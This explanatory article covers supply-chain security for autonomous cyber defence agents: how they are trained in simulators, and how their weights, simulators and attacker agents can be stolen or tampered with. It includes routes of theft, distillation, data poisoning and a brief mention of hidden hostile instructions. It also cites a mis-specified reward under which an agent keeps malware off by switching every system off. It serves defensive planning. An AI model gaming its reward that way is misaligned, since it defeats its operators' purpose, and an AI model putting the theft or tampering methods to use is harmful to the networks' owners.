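# Supply-chain security for autonomous cyber defence agents, and the policy responses

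## What autonomous cyber defence agents are and how they are built

An autonomous cyber defence agent (or defence agent) is an AI system that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without human approval of each step. It may disconnect an infected machine from the network, wipe a server and restore it to a clean state, block an address at the firewall, or set up a decoy to draw an intruder away from real data. Defence and intelligence organisations have led the work on these agents since about 2017, because an attack can spread faster than people can respond. Building an agent takes data, software, models and the work of many suppliers. Someone who gains access to any of these may be able to steal the agent or alter it before it runs.

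Experts disagree about what counts as an autonomous cyber defence agent. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found that they differ over the range of tasks an agent should have, where it can operate, its authority to carry out its own decisions, and the role of its human operators. The paper defines the agent broadly, as one that can act anywhere in the network it defends but never outside it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes three human roles, as the technology news site DIGIT reported in August 2026. People may approve each action before it happens ("in the loop"), monitor the system and step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or leave it to run without review ("out of the loop"). A system that needs approval for every action falls outside the definition of a defence agent, however much AI it contains.

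### Acting and detecting

Most AI in cybersecurity detects threats by reading logs and network traffic, then alerts a person, who decides what to do. Lohn and colleagues reviewed research on reinforcement learning in cybersecurity and found about five times as many applications in detection as in response. They illustrate the limits of detection with HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used against Ukraine in February 2022 to make computers unusable. Engineers analysed and named it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian machines a month into the war.

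*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) lists what agents can do in current training environments. They can create decoy machines to help detect attacks, respond by adding firewall rules, blocking addresses or isolating machines, and restore machines to their original state. These powers make a compromised agent more dangerous than a compromised detector, which may miss an intrusion. The agent can disrupt the network itself because it already has permission to isolate and wipe machines.

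### How an agent learns from a simulated incident

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The defence agent ("blue") protects a simulated network against an attacker agent ("red"), while simulated users ("green") sometimes generate ordinary activity. At each step the defence agent picks an action, then receives an observation and a reward.

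Suppose the red agent scans a file server. In CybORG, a widely used simulator, the standard observation has two fields for each machine, which record the red agent's latest activity there and how far it has compromised the machine. The server's entry changes from "none, not compromised" to "scan, not compromised". The defence agent does nothing. On the next turn the red agent breaks in and gains high-level privileges, and the entry becomes "exploit, privileged".

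The defence agent can now restore the server or leave it alone. Hicks and colleagues give sample rewards of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Training aims to maximise not the next reward but the discounted sum of all later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. This example uses γ = 0.9 over five steps, and assumes that the −2 applies on every step while the server stays compromised and that the attacker does not return after a restoration. Restoring the server immediately gives −1 on the first step and +0.1 on each of the next four, for a discounted total of about −0.69, while doing nothing gives −1.9 on all five steps, for a discounted total of about −7.78.

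An untrained agent does not have this calculation to guide it. It tries both actions over many simulated incidents, and the training program adjusts the numbers in its neural network so that "restore" becomes more probable whenever the observation is "exploit, privileged". The simulator then resets the simulated computer network and the exercise starts again. Oesch and colleagues say training takes at least thousands of rounds, and possibly millions. Developers use a simulator because nobody can rebuild a working network that often, and an agent learning on one would make mistakes that affect real users.

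An agent therefore learns the simulator's errors too. By default, a CybORG defence agent observes every move the attacker makes. Oesch and colleagues replaced this with detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% when the attacker adds a user and 5% when it opens a new session, and found that the rates markedly affected performance. A poorly chosen reward can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which could succeed by switching every system off. Someone who tampers with the simulator or the reward can therefore change the agent without touching its code.

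### Small trained agents and agents built on language models

Developers now use two main designs. The older one is a small neural network that learns its task from scratch in a training simulator, or gym. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released one such simulator, CybORG, as open-source software in 2021, and it became the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. Lohn and colleagues examined the second challenge, CAGE2. Its network had 13 computers, and an agent received 62 observations and could choose among 158 defensive actions. The winning entry used only 36 of them. Later work has moved towards several agents defending together. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on defence policies for operational networks, cites CAGE Challenge 4 as a gym for multiple agents.

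The newer design starts from a base model, in this case a large language model: a general-purpose model already trained on a great deal of text, usually by another party. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in joint guidance from 2026, describes these agents as relying on the model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Their developers put less effort into training a model from scratch and more into instructions, access to logs, and the software tools that let the model act, for example by isolating a machine. Some also train the model further on security examples.

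*COHORT* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents as opaque and difficult to move from one network to another, whereas agents built on language models can draw on general knowledge and explain their actions. It cites some evidence from a 2023 experiment by Rigaki and colleagues, in which language models acting as attackers in a simulated network matched or beat purpose-trained agents without training on that network. It is less clear whether the result carries over to defence, since a defender also has to keep services running. Hicks and colleagues argue instead for agents that learn only from interaction, because these do not depend on prior human knowledge, and adversaries often succeed by exploiting the assumptions people made when they designed a system.

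### Weights, the supply chain, and two kinds of harm

Both kinds of agent store what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of a neural network influences the next. The largest network in the CAGE2 winner connects 62 inputs to 64 intermediate nodes and those to 36 outputs, which takes 6,372 numbers. All its networks together have 20,938. At four bytes each, that makes a file of about 84 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. Anyone who copies the file can run the agent and search, with no time limit, for attacks that it handles badly.

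The weights of a large language model are far larger. Lohn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the largest models were approaching one trillion parameters. The company that made the model often keeps the weights on its own servers, where the agent's developer can neither leak nor inspect them.

The supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to an agent before and during its use: data, simulators, software, base models, hardware, contractors and update services. Harm through the supply chain takes two basic forms, theft and tampering. Theft is a loss of secrecy, in which someone copies the weights, training data or design. The agent goes on working as before, so its owner may not notice. If someone instead changes the agent, or something it learns from, so that it no longer does what its owner intended, that is tampering, a loss of integrity. One intruder can do both, but they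 require different protections. For example, encrypting a weights file makes it harder to steal but does not remove a false example that entered the training data months earlier.

### The 2023 report

*Autonomous Cyber Defence: A roadmap from lab to ops*, by Lohn and colleagues, put this problem on the policy agenda for defence agents in particular. It was a joint report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Between November 2022 and January 2023, the team carried out two literature reviews, interviewed 23 experts and ran experiments with CybORG and several CAGE agents. The interviewees came from government, industry, universities, defence research and international law, mainly in the UK, the US and Australia.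 Because the team chose them for their direct experience, the interviews show what concerned well-placed people but can't establish how common each concern was.

The researchers' main finding was that no autonomous cyber defence system had reached operational use. The agents were still tiny. The CAGE2 winner had 20,938 parameters, while AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had 8.2 million. The researchers could not yet say how to add a device to the network an agent defends after training, because the shape of the agent's neural network was fixed from the start. They listed six requirements for a trustworthy system, including security against leaks, theft and compromise.

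Where an agent runs affects how easy it is to steal. If it runs on the routers and computers it defends, an adversary who breaks into them can probably copy and reverse-engineer it. An agent in a separate data centre is easier to protect, but attackers may then interfere with the messages between it and the network.

Section 3.7 turns to the supply chain, in a single paragraph. Lohn and colleagues warn that an adversary need not wait for a finished agent, and may steal or compromise it at any point in its development. They name three possible responses:

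- sharing information about threats and about good practice in supply-chain security
- legislated security standards
- export restrictions.

They note that legislation and export restrictions would depart significantly from the norms of the time. They also caution policymakers against interfering with the exchange of knowledge and data in ways that could stifle a young field.

The paragraph draws on interviews, about half a dozen of which it cites, and describes no actual case of theft or tampering. It also doesn't rank the responses or estimate their cost. Elsewhere the report says that it was too early for concrete recommendations on export controls or the security of agents. It does recommend that developers release gyms and trained agents to attract researchers, and that governments and companies share more data about networks and threats. These recommendations are in tension with secrecy,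 and the report doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

### Deployment since 2023

Oesch and colleagues, writing in 2024, still found no practical use of defence agents. Trials have since become more realistic. The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory funded for four years to March 2025, spent more than £20 million on research. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, one team worked on deploying several cooperating agents to a close stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's platform management system. Another put an agent on a military research drone and held initial field trials. Frazer-Nash, an engineering company, led this part of the programme, so the newsletter is a contractor's account of its own work. It reports that the drone agent integrated successfully with the system, but doesn't give the rate at which the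 agent stopped attacks. Frazer-Nash placed more than 100 tasks with suppliers, including small firms and universities, which shows that work on such agents can pass through many organisations.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested agents on a virtualised network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out without disrupting services more than necessary. Those trained by reinforcement learning defended more efficiently overall than agents following hand-written rules, and came closest to the performance of human operators. They could also handle a changing number of machines without retraining, which addresses part of the problem Lohn and colleagues left open. A virtualised network is still a test environment, and much research is even further from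 practice. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study with British government funding, uses abstract simulations and treats thorough evaluation as a prerequisite for deployment.

Organisations have begun to use agents built on language models. An NCSC article that New Business republished in 2026 reports this of AI agents in general, names cyber defence as one area of benefit, and advises organisations to start small and give agents only low-risk tasks. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents joint work with the NCSC on using the most advanced models to harden systems and improve threat detection. Such uses can be valuable without being autonomous defence, since a model that finds a flaw for an engineer to repair has not acted on a live network.

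The NCSC's advice explains why authority to act is spreading slowly. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers face mostly technical problems while defenders face organisational ones. A defender who shuts down the wrong server harms the business, so defenders can't risk breaking things as freely as attackers can. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate them starting with the least risky, which are often tasks that advise a person. Chismon expects that autonomous defence might struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks unless defenders change their approach.

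Governments nevertheless plan to go much further. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 commits the government to rapidly adopting AI agents for network defence, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, is planning a national system called Cyber Shield and wants it running within five years, Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported in May 2026. The plan pairs red agents that look for weaknesses with blue agents that defend in real time, and The Record reports that the organisations whose networks they protect would control both. The NCSC acknowledges significant challenges in delivering the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

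None of these sources documents a defence agent with broad authority in routine use. This is weaker evidence than the 2023 finding, which was based on a dedicated study, and security companies or military units may be running agents that they do not discuss publicly.

The agents' supply chain has changed more visibly than their deployment. In 2023 the typical agent was a small network that its developers could train themselves in an open-source training environment. According to a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence research institute, many organisations will probably rely in the short term on tools from the companies that build the most advanced models. The commentary raises the question of how government, defence and critical infrastructure can avoid becoming dependent on those companies' tools. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, has said that British systems need not be made in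 Britain, provided the country carefully manages its supply chains, dependencies and data.

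## Listing the supply chain and deciding what to protect

An organisation has to know what is in its supply chain to manage it carefully. An inventory lists everything that goes into a defence agent, everything produced during development, and the people and companies who handle each item. It is best to start the inventory before training, because training creates many copies of sensitive files that are difficult to trace afterwards.

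Suppose an electricity company with a control room and 40 substations wants an agent that can isolate infected machines on its office and control-room networks. The company licenses a large language model from an AI vendor, keeps its own copy, and trains it further by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the company's network. A contractor builds the simulator, a cloud company rents out the computers for training, and another firm tests the finished agent. Real projects divide the work in similar ways. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes a British programme of the same name in which Frazer-Nash supplied the agents and QinetiQ provided the environments for training and evaluating them.

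### The inventory procedure

1. Follow the agent from raw data to the live network and write down each item on the way. The list should cover network and incident data, the simulator, attacker agents, reward code, the base model, software libraries, the computing provider, contractors, trained weights, test results, the deployment package (the files that staff install) and the update service.
2. For each item, ask who supplies it, who can read it, who can change it, and what would follow if someone copied or altered it. The answers should reflect actual access, including that of cloud administrators and contractors' former staff whose accounts still work.
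3. Rank the items by the harm a copy would do, then rank them again by the harm an alteration would do.
4. Give each outside company the rank of the most sensitive item it can reach.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever a supplier, the model or the network changes.

Developers who use a language model to design an agent's reward, or to add to it during training, should list the model's provider as a supplier. This supplier is easy to miss because reward code looks like something developers write themselves. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) obtained its reward structures by describing the desired behaviour to a commercial language model. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model guided a defence agent during training through a small bonus added to its reward.

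The table gives the electricity company's results. A rank of 1 means "protect first".

| Item and supplier | Who can read it | Who can change it | If someone copies it | If someone alters it | Secrecy rank | Integrity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and incident data (company) | Security team, simulator contractor | Security team | Reveals machines, weak points and past responses | Agent prepares for the wrong attacks | 2 | 8 |
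| Simulator (contractor) | Contractor, developers, cloud company | Contractor, developers, cloud company | Provides a map and a place to rehearse | Agent learns habits that fail on the real network | 3 | 7 |
| Attacker agent (developers) | Developers, cloud company | Developers, cloud company | Provides a tool trained to attack this network | Agent practises against a poor opponent | 1 | 10 |
| Reward code (developers) | Developers, cloud company | Developers, cloud company | Shows which machines matter most | Agent pursues the wrong goal | 7 | 6 |
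| Base model (AI vendor) | Vendor, its customers, cloud company | Vendor, developers, cloud company | Costs the vendor more than the company | Hidden behaviour passes into the agent | 8 | 5 |
| Software libraries (open-source projects) | Anyone | Project maintainers | No harm, as they are public | Hostile code runs with the developers' access | 10 | 4 |
| Trained weights (developers) | Developers, cloud company | Developers, cloud company | Thief can search for attacks the agent misses | Agent behaves differently | 6 | 3 |
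| Test results (testing firm) | Testing firm, developers | Testing firm | Lists attacks that beat the agent | A faulty agent passes | 5 | 9 |
| Deployment package (developers) | Developers, operations team | Developers, operations team | Exposes weights, settings and access keys | Altered agent runs with real powers | 4 | 2 |
| Update service (developers) | Developers, operations team | Developers | Shows which version is running | Altered agent reaches every site | 9 | 1 |
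| Computing provider (cloud company) | Its administrators | Its administrators | Exposes everything used in training | Weights change during training | 1 | 3 |
| Contractors (simulator builder, testing firm) | Their staff | Their staff | Exposes network data and the simulator | Simulator or test results change | 2 | 7 |

The secrecy and integrity rankings differ considerably. Software libraries don't need to be secret, but a malicious one can access whatever the developers can. The update service holds little worth stealing, but it can replace the agent on every machine after testing has finished. Later changes generally face fewer checks, so the weights, deployment package and update service rank highest for integrity.

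The deployment package ranks fairly high for secrecy because of the data and keys that come with the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, warns that agents built on language models accumulate organisational data and the secret keys to other services, which makes them attractive targets.

These ranks are judgements about one company. If the company used the vendor's model over the internet instead of keeping a copy, the vendor could also see whatever the agent sent from the live network, and would rank much higher for secrecy.

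### How the simulator and incident data reveal the network

A thief can learn a great deal from the material used to develop an agent, even without obtaining the agent itself. Hicks and colleagues advise that a simulated network should at least reflect the topology (which machines connect to which), traffic flows, service dependencies, machine roles and configuration. They also advise developers to specify the critical machines and model what the defender's monitoring tools would actually detect.

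The electricity company's simulator therefore contains the route from an office computer to a substation, the machines most worth attacking on the way, and a good indication of which steps would raise an alarm. An intruder who steals it can practise for months without touching the company's systems. A more realistic simulator should produce a better agent, but it is also more useful to a thief.

Incident data also reveals the company's past security failures. Suppose one record describes an intruder who moved from the billing system to the control-room network through a forgotten remote-access server, and staff took nine hours to notice. Even if the company has since removed the server, anyone who reads the record learns what kind of mistake the company makes and how long an intruder might have before being noticed. Lohn and colleagues found that private companies regard data about their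 networks and attacks on them as proprietary, and that national security bodies tightly control data on incidents, responses and weaknesses.

Experiments with CAGE2, whose two main scripted attackers are B-line and Meander, give some idea of how much a network map helps an attacker. According to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), B-line attackers know the network's topology in advance, which makes their attacks more persistent and harder to stop than those of Meander attackers, which explore at random. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) tested a defence agent against both on a version of the network with 1,000 machines. The agent averaged −2.40 against Meander and −50.77 against B-line, where scores closer to zero are better. Not all of the gap comes from having the map, because the scripts also differ in strategy, and an attacker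 exploring at random has much more to search on a large network.

The electricity company can reduce its exposure by doing most of the training on synthetic networks. Miles (2024) reports in *AI vs. AI*, a conference poster on work for the British programme, that researchers used GPT-4 to create 80 synthetic network configurations with an average of 24 computers each. Agents trained on more networks were better at defending unfamiliar ones. The company could therefore send synthetic networks to the cloud company and keep the accurate simulator on its own computers for the last stage of training, although its real network is far larger than the synthetic ones Miles describes.

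An agent's trained weights may need some of the same protection as the simulator. Lohn and colleagues suggest controlled facilities that would let agents train on a private network without revealing its details to their developers. They add that the agents may be able to extract some of those details. If so, the weights could carry them out of the facility.

### The attacker agent

The company ranks the attacker agent first for secrecy because a thief may be able to use it immediately. Someone with the necessary skill still has to turn a map into an attack, whereas a capable attacker agent supplies much of that skill.

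A defence agent may not need such an opponent. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues could not say whether it was feasible to build defenders without also building attackers, though they noted that all the major gyms could produce both. The CAGE designers had avoided the problem by writing simple attackers by hand. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) reports that CAGE2 tested its entries against three attackers, all following fixed rules. Such a script works only inside the simulation and is already public, so losing it would do almost no harm. Lohn and colleagues expected that more realistic challenges might require more intelligent attackers, and thought it might be wise to build both an attacker and a defender only if there was reason to believe that the defender would win.

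Scripted attackers have remained common since then, partly for practical reasons. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* used only the CAGE2 attackers because designing a new one is difficult, and *Ask the Expert* still used B-line and Meander in October 2026.

Some researchers also prefer scripted attackers for technical reasons. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (2024), Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained agents to protect a simulated convoy of military vehicles from false navigation messages. The attacker followed written rules, but its location, starting time and other details varied. The researchers did not use a learning attacker because two systems training against each other might learn only to beat each other, and because it would have complicated the training. Their agents successfully defended the convoy against the scripted attack.

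Variety in the attackers used for training may matter as much as intelligence. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compared an agent trained against both CAGE2 attacker scripts with one trained against only the Meander script. The agent trained against both did slightly better even against Meander.

The argument for using attackers that learn is that a real intruder will look for whatever the defender handles worst. Hicks and colleagues think fixed attackers are useful early in development, but that using only fixed attackers is likely to produce brittle defenders. They recommend varied attackers that can change strategy and, where feasible, attackers and defenders that train against each other. Their advice comes from a workshop of 25 specialists, not from an experiment comparing the alternatives.

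Miles reports that BAE Systems, a defence company, trained successive generations of attackers and defenders and combined the defenders into a weighted group. It then measured "exploitability", which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to those the defender finds hardest. In the CAGE2 simulator, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, where a value of zero or less means the attacker could find no better method. In PrimAITE, another simulator, it fell by 81% but stayed above zero. This is good evidence that learned attackers can expose weaknesses and help remove them, at least in simulation. It doesn't establish that a wide enough set of scripted attacks would have failed to do the same.

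Other work supports this, but not conclusively. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extended CAGE Challenge 4, where only defenders could train, so that attackers could train too. One of its research questions was whether training both sides together lowers the best performance that either can reach. *CoDeL* (2026) studied a related problem, hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. A defender trained alongside an attacker let through 8.1% of attacks in one unfamiliar set, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative. But the alternatives were separate systems, so training against an attacker may not explain the whole difference.

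The electricity company should start with varied scripts and train an attacker only if tests show that the scripts no longer find weaknesses. It then has three ways to manage the risk, which it can combine.

- Limit what the attacker can do. Lohn and colleagues recommend research into weakening attackers without making the defenders worse. An attacker that chooses "exploit" from a menu in a simulation is much less dangerous than one that issues working commands. Miles describes both kinds. One team's attackers found and took over a target in simulated networks of 10 machines, while another team's environment connected its attacker to Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing networks by attacking them. The attacker connected to real tools gives more realistic practice and would be worse to lose.
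- Secure it. The company could keep the attacker on isolated computers that only a few people can use, and would then have it ready to test each new version of the defence agent. In the table the cloud company can read the attacker, so training it on the company's own machines would lower the cloud company's secrecy rank as well.
- Delete it once training ends. This removes the file but also the means of repeating the test. Training also leaves saved copies and earlier generations, and all of them have to go. Anyone who still has the simulator, the attacker's reward code and enough computing power can train a replacement, so deletion protects less than it seems to.

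Language models complicate these choices because, as *COHORT* noted, they can act as attackers without training on the target network. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) uses a mixed design, in which an unchanged language model sets the plan every 20 steps and a smaller trained network chooses each action. A developer that deletes such an attacker removes only the trained network and its instructions. Anyone else with access to the language model can still use it, so the developer controls a smaller share of the danger.

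### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in software. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, an organisation can search its lists to find out which systems contain that library. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges on its 2026 page about the document that AI systems may need additional elements.

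The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed such elements, working with the European Commission. The group consists of the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the US, the UK and Japan. Its document came out on 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It develops an outline from BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and has 50 elements in seven groups, which the electricity company could complete as follows.

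| Group | Elements | What the company would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with which tool, plus a digital signature |
| System | 9 | The agent's models, databases and software, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The vendor, version, earlier models it came from, training methods, licence and a hash of the weights |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the incident data came from, how staff processed it and how sensitive it is |
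| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and a link to any list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation and measures such as uptime |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code. The company can use the hash to confirm that the base model it installs is the one on the list. If whoever compiles the list cannot access the model file, the G7 group advises recording the hash as unknown. This will probably be the entry for a model that runs only on its vendor's servers.

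A file can match its hash and still be unsafe. If someone poisoned the incident data before the company calculated the hash, the false records would match. A signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have left something out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends consulting bills of materials when buying AI agents and keeping a registry of trusted components. It also warns that compromised components can be very difficult to detect.

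The G7 list is also narrower than the inventory. It has no separate elements for a training simulator, reward code or attacker agent, though a developer could mention them under training methods or components. It covers security controls but not the names of everyone who can read or change each item. The company therefore needs both documents. It should be careful about who receives the full bill of materials, because a list of software versions and security controls would also help an attacker.

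None of the elements is mandatory, and the G7 group considers a bill of materials insufficient without tools that connect it to vulnerability scans and security warnings. The French agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to change as AI develops, according to its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). A later version could add an AI system's level of autonomy. The group recognised that this would help readers judge the damage from a compromise but did not make it a separate element, partly because countries may deal with it through safety requirements. The electricity company should record it anyway, since an agent that can only raise an alert and one that can disconnect a control room may have identical lists of components.

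## Preventing theft of the agent during development

A thief who stole the items the electricity company most needs to keep secret could gain a working copy of the defence agent, knowledge of how to evade it, or a usable attacker agent. A working copy would save a rival the cost of development. Someone planning to attack the company would care more about how to evade the agent, which they may learn from test results or reward code as well as from the agent itself.

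### Routes of theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It is based on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

An intruder often enters through something much less important than the model. The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. An intruder could take over a developer's laptop at the electricity company in the same way, steal the developer's login and use it on the training servers. Those servers hold the weights, the simulator and the attacker agent, so one intrusion could expose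 all three. Requiring a separate login for each would limit the loss.

Insiders already have a login, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. They may act from a grievance, take a bribe, give in to blackmail or apply for the job in order to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal techniques and know-how, and an insider can share some of this knowledge from memory in a brief conversation. For example, a developer who knows that the agent ignores slow file copying at night can tell someone without copying any files.

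Contractors and cloud providers have insider access, though they are not the company's employees. Encrypting stored files gives limited protection against a cloud provider's administrators, because the computers must decrypt the weights to train or run the agent.

Training also produces extra copies of the agent, because developers save its weights at intervals so that they can resume after a failure, and they may send some versions to testers. The company could protect the finished agent well and still lose last month's version from a tester's laptop. That version would still be useful to an attacker because it probably shares many weaknesses with the current one. The company should keep a register of copies, set a deletion date for each, and have testers work on the company's own computers.

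If a developer installs the agent on customers' machines, anyone who controls one of those machines can reverse-engineer the software. If the machine also holds the decryption key, encryption only slows them down. Developers can leave out anything the agent doesn't need to run, such as reward code and test results, but they must include the weights.

A thief can use distillation to copy a model without obtaining its files. The thief sends the model many inputs, records its answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. For a defence agent, the inputs would be descriptions of a network under attack and the answers would be defensive actions. Even if the copy is too poor to defend a network, it may be good enough for an attacker to practise against.

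| Route | Working copy | Knowledge of how to evade the agent | Attacker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Yes, from the training servers | Yes | Yes, if the developer has kept one |
| Insider | If their job gives access to the weights | Yes, even from memory | If they work on it |
| Contractor | Rarely | Yes, from the simulator or test results | Rarely |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trains there |
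| Leftover copies | Yes, perhaps an old one | Yes | If old versions remain |
| Reverse engineering | Yes | Yes | No, unless someone packaged it by mistake |
| Distillation | An imitation | Partly | No, but the answers could help to train one |

### RAND's five security levels

Strong protection against one kind of theft doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so RAND combined measures against every kind into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Its researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method of attack against an average technology company. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents scores above 1. RAND revised the lists of measures in further consultations with experts.

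Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives a selection.

| Level | What it should withstand | Measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, minimum necessary access, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, control of all copies, security tests by outsiders, reviews of suppliers |
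| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, decoys, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

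The SL3 interfaces let someone use a model without reading its weights. The electricity company's testers, for example, could submit a simulated incident and receive the agent's chosen action, but would have no command for opening the weights file. SL4 requires confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing, even from the computer's administrators, and so would address the problem of the cloud administrators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider the technology ready for production use.

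SL2 is unlikely to be enough for the electricity company. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and the company gives three outside firms access to sensitive items. The company should aim for SL3. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but the company could reasonably make an exception for the attacker agent, since keeping a small file on a disconnected computer costs little.

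The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, which are therefore informed judgements rather than tested guarantees. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

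RAND's security levels also cover only the theft of weights, not tampering or the theft of training data or source code. A company that meets SL3 for its weights could still have its simulator stolen or train on poisoned data.

### Work towards the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out in more detail what SL5 would involve. The preliminary draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from leading AI laboratories. The group plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

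The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Its "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave is in a single building, and a hardware device limits how fast data can leave it. Only people who have passed the highest level of vetting can enter the most secure areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs.

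Several parts of this design don't exist yet or may not work. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial AI chips fall short of the requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory protection depends on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers don't design such protections to withstand physical attack. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.

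The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. This plan is not evidence that any laboratory has reached SL5. RAND's experts generally understood that many organisations already used many of the lower-level measures. But RAND did not write the levels as a compliance scheme, so a buyer whose supplier claims to meet SL3 should ask which measures it has adopted and who tested them.

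### Known cases of theft and distillation

Much of the public evidence of theft consists of accusations. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

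The distillation cases described here also rest on claims by companies and governments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced those it closed.

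Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical evidence, which industry partners corroborated in some cases. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution from the post. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and campaigns for export controls, which it says the findings support.

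Companies and US officials made further accusations in 2026.

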